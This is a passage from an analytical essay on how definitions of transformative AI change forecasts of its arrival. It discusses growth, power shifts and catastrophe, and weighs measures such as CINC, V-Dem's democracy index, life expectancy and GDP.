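Now suppose that growth can no longer accelerate after a catastrophe. If *g* is the yearly rate at which growth acceleration occurs and *c* the yearly rate of catastrophe, the probability that growth accelerates within *t* years becomes *g* / (*g* + *c*) × (1 − e^(−(*g* + *c*)*t*)). The median wait for growth to accelerate rises to about 20 years, and in 20% of cases growth never accelerates.

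| Invented example | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 30 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, ignoring catastrophe | 33% | 55% | 70% | 100% |
| Growth, if catastrophe rules it out | 31% | 51% | 62% | 80% |
| Any of the three events | 50% | 75% | 88% | 100% |

The median wait would be about 12 years if either growth or a shift of power were enough to meet the definition, but about 45 years if both were required.

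Independence is the least realistic assumption, because AI that could help overthrow a government might also speed up the economy. If half of the power shifts coincided with a growth acceleration, the combined rate would fall from 7% to 6%, and the median wait would be about 12 years. If every power shift and every catastrophe coincided with an acceleration, the rate would return to 4%, and the extra criteria would not change the date because none would be met before growth accelerated.

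A single easily met criterion can also dominate the forecast, which is the dilution Dafoe worries about. Suppose someone adds a fourth event with a yearly chance of 10%, such as a very costly cyberattack. The median wait for the first event drops to about four years, and that event is a cyberattack in 59% of cases.

Something similar can happen in real surveys. The experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes. These outcomes included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. The financial example is far easier to reach than the other two.

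### Dates that cannot be compared

Writers often compare forecasts of transformative AI as if they all referred to the same event. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, see a growing consensus that transformative AI is approaching fast, and list expected arrival dates of 2027, 2032, 2033, 2040 and 2047 from different sources. They define it as AI that can perform every economically valuable task better than people, but the 2040 date comes from Cotra, who defined it by its effect on growth. The 2047 date comes from a survey of AI researchers. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, report that earlier surveys of this kind asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

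Part of the twenty-year spread must reflect real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The rest may come from the definitions, and the list alone isn't enough to separate the two. Chow and colleagues also cite a survey in which the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050 and the median economist expected it after 2070. They warn that the results were sensitive to the question's wording.

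A single projection can give two dates, depending on which milestone is used. David Roodman's projection of economic output reaches infinity in 2047, but Kokotajlo calculates in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that it would imply transformative AI, by Cotra's definition, in 2037.

Some forecasters report a median only for the cases in which the event happens. In the invented example, if catastrophe can prevent growth from accelerating, the median wait in the cases where growth does accelerate is ln 2 / 0.05, or about 14 years. The risk of catastrophe makes accelerated growth less likely, but a reader who saw only this figure would think the risk had shortened the wait by three years.

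The same caution applies to a recent AGI forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who held all of these views would put the overall chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI would become more likely than not only between those years.

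The institute's experts also gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's overall impact would be at least comparable to agriculture's by 2040. That is higher than the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the figures above. The experts therefore seem to think AI could have an impact this large before it meets this demanding definition of AGI.

Changing the definition can also hide a disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people who were concerned about AI risk and people who were sceptical of it how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group said 20% and the sceptics 0.12%, a ratio of more than 160 to 1. On a wider question, which covered a thousand years and also counted very low well-being, the concerned group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. Some of this convergence comes from the longer period rather than the wider list of outcomes,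 but a reader who saw only the second pair of numbers would conclude that the groups almost agreed.

### A catastrophe that counts twice

People who worry about AI often ask how likely a catastrophe is if AI becomes transformative. If causing a catastrophe is one way for AI to count as transformative, the definition partly determines the answer.

In the invented example, switching from the growth-only definition to the broad one more than doubles the apparent risk of a catastrophe, even though the chance of one in any given year is the same under both. Under the growth-only definition, the chance of a catastrophe in the ten years after the milestone is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. Under the broad definition, the milestone is itself a catastrophe in one case out of seven, and in the other six the chance of one in the next ten years is again about 9.5%. The total is 1/7 + (6/7 × 9.5%), or about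 22%.

Chow and colleagues make this split, dividing Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI into "aligned" AI, which makes world GDP grow by more than 30% a year, and "unaligned" AI, which causes human extinction. *Existential risk from transformative AI* (Growiec, 2024) similarly describes it as a threshold beyond which civilisation will either greatly accelerate its growth or vanish. If those are the only two possibilities, the chance of extinction given transformative AI is the share of cases the forecaster assigns to the second. AI that put a dictator in power without changing growth would fit neither category.

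A growth-only definition avoids the double counting but can leave out important cases. In the example, a catastrophe comes before faster growth 20% of the time, and an estimate of the risk after growth accelerates leaves those cases out. If Kokotajlo is right that the point of no return will probably come first, these cases matter most.

Forecasters can avoid both problems by making the condition a capability. Growiec and Prettner define transformative AI by the tasks it can do when they discuss the probability of extinction after it arrives. The same method works for growth. One question on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, is whether, if human-level artificial intelligence is developed, world GDP will grow by at least 30% in any of the following 15 years. In January 2025 the combined forecast was 60%. If the condition had been that AI causes explosive growth, the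 answer would have been 100% by definition.

### Good and bad news in one number

Most people would want faster growth to come sooner and a catastrophe never to come. A single date for whichever comes first cannot help them work toward both goals. The date might move from 2040 to 2035 because scientists were about to cure many diseases or because a government was close to building an army of robots.

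Participants in a forum discussion of an AI survey, *Is one question combining the risk of “too much” AI use*, disagreed about the similar problem of whether a single survey question should cover the dangers of both overusing and underusing AI. One defended combining the two in one category because in both cases humanity could have avoided an existential catastrophe by making different decisions about AI. Another replied that avoiding them required very different actions.

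Financial markets offer a more precise version of the problem. Chow and colleagues argue that people would save less if they expected either explosive growth, which would make them richer, or extinction, which would leave them no future to save for. Lower saving would then raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In a simple textbook model, the real interest rate is *r* = *ρ* + *m* + *θg*, where *ρ* is people's impatience, *m* the yearly chance of death, *g* the growth of consumption, and *θ* a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them.

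Suppose, with invented numbers, that *ρ* is 1%, *θ* is 1, growth is 2% and the chance of extinction is zero. The interest rate is then 3%. If people come to expect 5% growth, it rises to 6%. If they instead expect no extra growth but a 3% chance of extinction each year, it also rises to 6%. An investor watching the rate could tell that people expected an enormous change, but not whether it would be good or bad. The model does not clearly predict a higher rate if people expect a coup that leaves growth and death rates unchanged, so this test would miss some shifts of power.

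Share prices are harder to interpret. Expected growth might raise them and expected extinction would lower them, so Chow and colleagues consider the net effect ambiguous. Share prices could barely move even if investors expected drastic changes.

Net change can be zero even when gross change is large. Suppose AI adds ten years to the lives of half the world's people and takes ten years from the lives of the other half. Average life expectancy would stay the same, but everyone's life would be ten years longer or shorter. A welfare total that also included wealth and freedom could hide even more, because large gains in wealth might offset the loss of elections.

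Net change is a poor test of whether AI has transformed the world. Gross change is a better one, but it needs a baseline. Firms create and destroy millions of jobs even in an ordinary year, so only gains and losses far above the usual level should count. Net change is still the right figure for judging whether AI has made the world better, if people can agree on how to weigh the gains against the losses.

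Forecasts from the summer of 2026 give a possible example. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts expected rapid AI progress to make Americans live much longer and rich countries grow more than twice as fast. Yet they thought the world's average life satisfaction would hardly change. Some expected the gains to be shared unequally, or AI to cause a "crisis in human purpose". Others noted that even the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had barely moved the average. The flat forecast might mean that gains and harms will cancel out, or only that this measure responds to very little.

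### Which definition suits which purpose?

A grant-maker deciding whether AI deserves any attention has good reason to use a broad definition. Karnofsky was looking for causes with extreme outcomes, and an extreme harm justifies attention as much as an extreme benefit does. In the invented example, a 75% chance of at least one of the three events within 20 years would be a strong case for hiring staff, but it would help much less in choosing between a project to secure elections and one to prevent pandemics.

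People who plan safety work need to know how long they have, so growth matters to them mainly as a warning sign. They should care more about the earliest plausible date than about the median. In the example, the chance of a power shift or a catastrophe reaches 10% after three and a half years. A safety team that planned around the 17-year median for growth could finish its work far too late.

Kokotajlo makes a related point about the speed of AI takeoff. He would call a takeoff slow to the extent that five conditions hold in the period before a point of no return:

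- smaller failures give people a warning
- the important AI systems differ from one another
- many people are alarmed about the risk
- progress is spread over many projects
- the world is already strange and changing fast.

He admits that these conditions have no precise test, but he would rather work hard to make a relevant definition precise than use a precise one that misses what people care about. He adds that a list like this encourages people to ask whether some conditions might hold without the others. That is an advantage over a growth figure, but two observers could easily disagree about whether the world had become strange enough.

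Economic modellers need quantities that fit into equations, and growth or the share of automated tasks is enough for many of their questions. Chow and colleagues say the difference between those two definitions does not matter for their purposes, since AI that automated all mental work would plausibly speed up growth anyway. But even growth may be too crude for some models. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) replies to Chow and colleagues that "economic growth" is not really one thing.

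Modellers who study risk have to keep benefits and harms apart, because they can't weigh one against the other using a single probability that AI will bring "growth or extinction". Growiec and Prettner ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. With what they consider a realistic aversion to risk, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the chance of extinction, and might prefer not to develop transformative AI at all unless that chance could be reduced to zero. The result can change if there is no upper limit to how good life can be at any one time, because enormous wealth could then outweigh the risk.

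The best definition for a bet is one that both sides will still accept after one has lost. Growth works well because statistical offices publish figures for it. Whether a shift of power is "radical" is much easier to dispute. One solution is to name a jury in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute does this for AGI by asking whether more than half of its panel will agree that AGI exists.

An unexplained date is least useful to the public. Someone who reads that transformative AI is ten years away may picture cheap medicine, unemployment or killer robots, depending on what they already believe. In the example, the headline would be accurate and a growth acceleration would be the most likely first event, but there would be a 43% chance that something else came first. A journalist could add that breakdown in one sentence.

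### Separate forecasts

The obvious remedy is to forecast each kind of impact separately. The Forecasting Research Institute comes close to this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In two surveys between May and July 2026, it asked separate questions about growth, authoritarianism, catastrophe, health and happiness. For many of these, it also asked what would happen if AI progress by 2030 was slow or rapid. It defines these scenarios mainly by what AI can do, so a forecast of catastrophe under rapid progress is not circular.

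| What experts forecast | For comparison | Median forecast if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in advanced economies in 2050 | About 2% a year over the past two decades | 5% a year |
| Authoritarian countries among the ten largest economies in 2040 | Two now | About a 25% chance of four or more |
| AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity, by 2050 | 1% if progress is slow | 5% |
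| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years if progress is slow | 95 years |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million if progress is slow | 500,000 |

Growth of 5% a year would be remarkable for rich countries, but it is far below the 30% that Cotra's threshold implies. The median expert gave only a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would grow by even 10% in 2050. Yet the same panel gave about a one-in-four chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. A forecast based only on the panel's growth estimates would probably imply that nothing transformative was likely by mid-century, even with rapid AI progress.

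That does not mean the panel expects a transformation of power. Two large democracies could become authoritarian and later recover. The forecast also covers backsliding for any reason, so AI might not be the main cause, although the experts who gave higher numbers argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

Forecasts that depend on a scenario also need a probability for that scenario. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. At that probability, the rapid scenario would contribute only 0.23 × 5%, or about 1.2 percentage points, to the overall chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. However, the 23% is not quite a probability, because the institute had asked what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description.

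Metaculus also asks about power, growth and catastrophe separately. Its series of 33 questions, *Five Years After AGI* (2024), includes how power will be distributed. By July 2026, Metaculus users expected that five years after AGI the world economy would be growing by about 7% a year and the population would be about 8.8 billion. These are weak estimates, because only 35 people had forecast growth and 41 population. A larger group of 329 forecasters put the chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the human population by 95% or more at 30%.

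*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, by Brandt and Segal for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American research organisation, covers power alone. It reports what foreign-policy experts expect the global order to look like in 2035. Almost all of them agreed that AI companies were already gaining power relative to governments. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute and its co-authors, covers growth. It surveyed 560 people: 401 from the general public, 69 economists, 52 specialists from the AI industry or AI policy, and 38 forecasters with a strong record. It reports that the median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with the 2% that forecasters usually predict for the medium term. Someone who read only the first survey could conclude that AI was already changing the world order,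 while someone who read only the second could conclude that it would add half a percentage point to growth.

Military questions are harder to settle because governments keep secrets. A sensible way to handle this is to wait before judging the answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* includes a question on whether the United States or China will have put an artificial neural network into its nuclear command system before 2028, judged by what is publicly known in 2038. The ten-year delay makes an accurate answer more likely, but it also makes the answer useless as an early warning.

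Separate forecasts take longer to make and read, and a minister who asks when AI will change the world may not want five answers. They can also make the impacts seem unrelated. The panel's figures do not show whether experts expect authoritarianism in the same futures as fast growth or in different ones. In the invented example, the chances within ten years are 33% for growth, 18% for a power shift and 10% for a catastrophe. Without knowing how much these overlap, a reader could conclude only that the chance of at least one is between 33% and 61%.

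Planners can handle part of this with scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* describes five, based on how quickly AI improves and how concentrated its development is. A government can then prepare for rapid progress shared among many developers, or slower progress controlled by a few, instead of using one date for both.

A forecaster who also wants a headline number can ask the panel how likely it is that at least one of these changes will happen by a given year. Readers would then have that number along with the separate forecasts that explain it. If they had only the combined number, they couldn't work out how much of it came from growth, how much from power and how much from catastrophe.

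## How could a change in power or welfare be measured?

A broad definition is of little use if nobody can tell when AI has met it. Statistical offices publish growth figures every year but no figure for power. But political scientists have measured national strength and democracy for decades, and demographers have long records of living conditions and deaths. These measures can show that a large change has happened, but they are much worse at showing it early.

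### Military power

The most widely used measure of national power is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). It comes from Correlates of War, a research project that collects data on conflict between states. As Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* explains, the index has six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. Researchers work out a country's share of the world total for each component, then average the six shares:

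CINC = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ + *s*₅ + *s*₆) / 6

A country would score 1 only if it had all the world's people, steel, energy use and armed forces. According to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, the documentation for a software package used in conflict research, the highest recorded score is that of the United States in 1945. In 2007, China scored 0.199 and the United States 0.142.

The index uses shares, so it compares countries with one another, which Morris's war-making capacity does not. But it doesn't measure how well a country fights or what its weapons can do. America's record score came in the year it first used atomic bombs, yet the bombs could affect the score only through the money, energy and steel used to make them. The secret weapon imagined earlier, which could disarm a nuclear rival, would barely change the index.

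AI could even lower a country's CINC score while making its military stronger. Suppose a country has 12% of the world's soldiers and replaces half of them with better drones. Its share of soldiers falls to about 6.4%, which lowers its score by almost a percentage point. The score would recover only if the country's share of military spending, or of another component, rose by as much as its share of soldiers fell.

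The index is also published with a delay, and the current version ends in 2022. The quality of its data varies between countries and years, and Correlates of War advises caution when comparing the raw figures over time. One old version listed 15.2 million Russian military personnel in 2000 instead of 1.004 million. This typing error alone more than doubled Russia's score, from 0.05 to 0.11.

Researchers have long doubted that such totals measure power. Tellis (2000) notes in *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age* that some indices ranked the Soviet Union and Iraq as relatively significant powers. In 1991 the Soviet Union broke up, and an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait within weeks.

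Most calculations of power use gross indicators such as population and GDP. Michael Beckley, whose study of battles Ding and Dafoe cite, argues in *The Power of Nations* that these indicators are misleading because they count a country's assets and ignore its liabilities. He would subtract the liabilities and compare what is left, which he says reveals the weaknesses of countries such as China.

Suppose two countries each produce $10 trillion a year, but one has a billion people and the other 100 million. If meeting each person's basic needs costs $5,000 a year, the larger country has $5 trillion left for everything else, including war, while the smaller one has $9.5 trillion. CINC would probably still rank the larger country higher, because two of its six components are population counts.

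Beckley's criticism would become more important if AI replaced most workers. A large population would then add to a country's costs without adding much to its output, so an index that counts population as a strength would be less accurate than it is now. However, net resources are harder to calculate than gross ones, because someone has to decide which spending is a burden. Schools, for example, cost money now but may make a country stronger later. Neither measure would show whether a country had a new weapon.

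The choice of index can move the date of a shift in power by decades. On the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), China was already ahead of the United States in 2007. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022) uses a different index, projected under 29 scenarios. China overtakes the United States before 2060 in 26 of them, most often in the early 2040s. The paper also notes that some people think China has already overtaken the United States, while others think it unlikely to happen this century.

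The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, publishes an annual index of power in Asia. Its *China* (2026) still ranks China second, with a score of 73.6. China's score fell by 0.1 in a year, but its gap with the United States is the narrowest since the index began in 2018, because of American missteps. The Lowy Institute also judges that China now has an advantage in deploying force quickly and at scale in the Pacific. The total score can hide such a shift because military capability makes up only 17.5% of it. A 20-point rise in a country's military score would add just 3.5 points to the total.

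If forecasters chose one index in advance, they could avoid arguments about whether a milestone had been met, but they would still disagree about whether the index measured the right thing. For the military changes that worry Dafoe and Kokotajlo, a narrower measure would be better, such as the share of a country's nuclear weapons that would survive a surprise attack. Governments probably estimate this already but have good reason to keep their estimates secret.

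### Political control

Democracy indices come closer to what a broad definition needs. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses data from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project that involves more than 4,200 scholars and country experts and covers 202 countries and territories. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and has two parts. One covers elections, including whether parties can compete freely and whether elected officials hold power in practice. The other covers checks on the government by the legislature and courts, civil liberties and the rule of law.

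At the end of 2025, 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies, compared with 50% in 2005. Only 7% lived in liberal democracies, down from 17%. The average level of democracy has also fallen, but the size of the drop depends on whether small countries count as much as large ones.

| How countries are weighted | Peak of the index | Fall since the peak | How far back the 2025 level goes |
|---|---|---|---|
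| Equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | Lowest in more than 50 years |

Nord and colleagues prefer to weight countries by population because they do not think progress in a small country makes up for decline in a huge one. Someone studying power might prefer to weight countries by the size of their economies, which shows how much of the world's economic strength is in democratic countries.

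The share of people living in democracies is easier to understand than an average score, but it can jump when one large country is reclassified. According to Our World in Data, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India alone accounts for 1.4 billion of the people who lost that status. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies but say the true number could be from 74 to 95, because 21 countries are too close to the cutoff for democracy to classify with confidence. A milestone based on the average score would be less sensitive to these borderline cases.

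The index can show a concentration of power before an election is held. V-Dem's score for the legislature's ability to constrain the American president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in over a century, while the scores for elections stayed stable. Freedom of expression is often the first thing to decline when a country becomes more autocratic, so a decline there can also be an early sign.

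An annual index may still be too slow to detect a coup in time. The report on 2025 came out in March 2026, so readers had to wait about 14 months for a score that reflected events in January 2025. The faction imagined earlier needed only a year to cancel elections and jail its opponents. Experts also can't score a shift in power that is hidden from them. If an army's AI systems were secretly loyal to one person, the country's score would stay the same until that person used them.

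Gradual disempowerment is even harder to measure. V-Dem's definition of electoral democracy requires elected officials to hold power in practice, so in principle experts could lower a country's score if AI systems made all the real decisions. But parliament would still meet and vote, and the experts would have to judge whether its members understood or could change what they were voting on.

Forecasters could also credit AI with changes it did not cause. The share of people living in democracies fell from 50% to 26% in the 20 years to 2025. If someone in 2005 had defined a radical shift in political power as a fall of nearly half in that share, this change would have met the definition, but few people would say that AI was the main reason. Forecasters who use the index therefore also need to consider what would have happened without AI, as suggested earlier for coups.

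The same 20 years are evidence against relying on growth, because political control changed a great deal while the world economy grew at ordinary rates. Muehlhauser's charts would have shown a less consistent pattern if they had continued past 2000, since democracy has declined while incomes and life expectancy have risen.

V-Dem's scores can also change after publication. Every year, the project recalculates the whole dataset, including scores for past years, as it improves its data and adds experts. A score that just met a milestone in one edition might fall short of it in the next. Forecasters can deal with this by naming the edition that will settle the question.

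### Life expectancy and poverty

Life expectancy is a good measure of physical welfare because it reflects hunger, disease, violence and accidents, as well as the success of efforts to prevent them. Muehlhauser chose it for this reason. It is also unusually stable in normal times. The world average is now about 73 years.

A one-year disaster can distort life expectancy, because demographers calculate it from a single year's death rates. They work out how long a newborn would live on average if those rates continued for life. If a pandemic killed 10% of people at every age in one year, the calculation would be based on the pandemic happening again every year, and world life expectancy would fall from 73 years to about nine. If death rates returned to normal the next year, life expectancy would return to about 73.

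A forecaster who used life expectancy would notice a pandemic immediately but could badly misjudge its lasting effect. An average over 20 or 30 years would better show whether the change had lasted, but the forecaster would have to wait decades for the result. Neither measure reflects danger that has not yet caused deaths, so a country that a rival could destroy tomorrow can have the same life expectancy today as a safe one.

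Poverty figures depend on where researchers draw the line. The long-run chart that Muehlhauser uses counts people on less than $1 a day as extremely poor and people on less than $2 as poor. He suspects that a line of $5 or even $20 would show much the same historical trend. For AI the choice could matter more. If automation pushed half the workers in rich countries from $100 a day to $25, their lives would change enormously, but they would not count as poor by any of these lines.

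A measure of inequality would show such a change, but Muehlhauser found no long-run averages of inequality within countries. He also doubted that global inequality was a good measure of welfare. People compare themselves mostly with those nearby, and global inequality grew after industrialisation mainly because some countries escaped poverty, not because others became poorer.

Set against the invented cases from earlier, every measure has large gaps:

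| Invented case | CINC | Liberal Democracy Index | Life expectancy | Economic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faction seizes a large, rich country | Almost no change | Falls steeply, but the score comes out after the coup | No change, unless the faction kills very many people | Normal growth |
| A government secretly gains the ability to disarm a nuclear rival | Almost no change | No change | No change before a war | Normal growth |
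| A pandemic halves world output | Changes only if some countries lose more than others | Changes only if governments fall or take new powers | Falls very steeply, then may recover | Falls, then may grow fast |
| People become richer but lose influence to AI systems | Little change | May fall, if experts recognise the loss | Probably rises | Rises |

None of the four measures would detect the secret weapon. A forecast that includes such weapons could therefore be wrong without anybody finding out for years, but that is not a reason to leave military power out of the definition.

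### How clean is the growth figure?

These faults would be a strong reason to define transformative AI by growth alone if growth were always easy to measure. It is fairly easy to measure in an ordinary year, but much harder when one part of the economy changes far more than the rest.

GDP adds up different kinds of goods by multiplying the quantity of each by a price. To separate real growth from inflation, statisticians have to value the output of different years at the same prices, and they can choose which year's prices to use. The choice has little effect on measured growth if all prices change at about the same rate, but it can have an enormous effect if AI makes some things a hundred times cheaper.

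Suppose an economy produces only AI services and haircuts. At first people buy 100 of each, at $1 apiece. Ten years later they buy 10,000 AI services at one cent each and 110 haircuts, which still cost $1 each. Output rises from $200 to $10,110 when valued at the first year's prices, but from $101 to $210 when valued at the last year's prices.

| Prices used | Growth over ten years | Growth per year |
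|---|---|---|
| The first year's | About 51 times | 48% |
| Updated every year, with steady change in between | About 10 times | 26% |
| The last year's | About 2 times | 8% |

All three rows describe the same economy, but it would pass Cotra's threshold of about 30% growth a year only on the first calculation. Many statistical offices now update prices every year and link the results, which avoids the extremes. But as AI services became cheaper, people might spend a smaller share of their income on them. Measured growth would then depend more and more on haircuts and other things AI had not improved.

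Valuing goods at old prices can make a trivial change look enormous. Suppose a painted portrait once cost $1,000, and each of the world's eight billion people now uses AI to make one a month for free. Those portraits would be worth $96 trillion a year at the old price, nearly as much as the whole world economy produces, and nothing at the new one. Most people would probably value them somewhere in between, but much closer to nothing.

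Coyle and Poquiz point out that GDP leaves out most of the benefit from goods people do not pay for, and the free portraits are also an example of this. If AI gave everyone excellent free medical advice, doctors might earn less and GDP could fall, even though people were healthier.

Growth figures also change after publication, because statistical offices issue a first estimate quickly and revise it for years as fuller records come in. Muehlhauser notes that adding up production, spending or income gives somewhat different totals in practice. In theory the totals would be the same, since one person's spending is another's income.

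Revisions of a percentage point or so would hardly matter for a 30% growth threshold, and both sides of a bet could agree in advance on which office's figures to use. But those figures would show only that the economy had passed the threshold under that office's method of handling prices. Requiring a broad definition to have a single undisputed measure would therefore hold it to a standard that growth doesn't meet either.

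### Asking a panel

Another approach is to ask people to judge AI's impact as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it asked its experts how likely AI's impact was to rival agriculture's by 2040. Each expert decides how to weigh lives against incomes or elections, so the question needs no formula for it.

The answer is a forecast, not a measurement. Somebody will still have to decide in 2040 whether AI's impact was comparable to agriculture's. The institute could put that question to a panel, as it plans to do for the existence of AGI. The members would be comparing their own time with a change that took thousands of years and that none of them had lived through. Some might give most weight to wealth and others to who held power, so two members could give the same answer for different reasons.

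Some existing measures already depend heavily on expert judgement, including V-Dem's scores and Morris's estimates of military force. V-Dem asks about hundreds of specific features of a country, such as whether the government censors the media, and combines the answers by a published method, so critics can see which answers caused a score to change. An expert panel on AI could work the same way, with separate questions about whether soldiers could still refuse an order and whether voters could still remove a government.

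A panel's standards may drift as its members get used to AI. People might call automated courts radical at first but unremarkable after living with them for ten years. To check for this, the organisers could write descriptions of several invented cases and ask the panel to rate them at the start and again every few years. If the ratings fell, it would mean the panel's standards had changed.

The organisers would also have to decide how much agreement is enough. With a simple majority, a panel of 100 could declare AI transformative by 51 votes one year and reverse itself by the same margin the next. Requiring two-thirds of the panel to agree in two successive years would make reversals rarer but would delay the declaration.

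A panel can decide how much a known loss of liberty matters compared with a known gain in health, but it needs other sources to establish how many people have died or what a government is hiding. Its members would not know about a secret weapon, for example, unless someone told them. Members living under a dictatorship might also not be free to say what they think.
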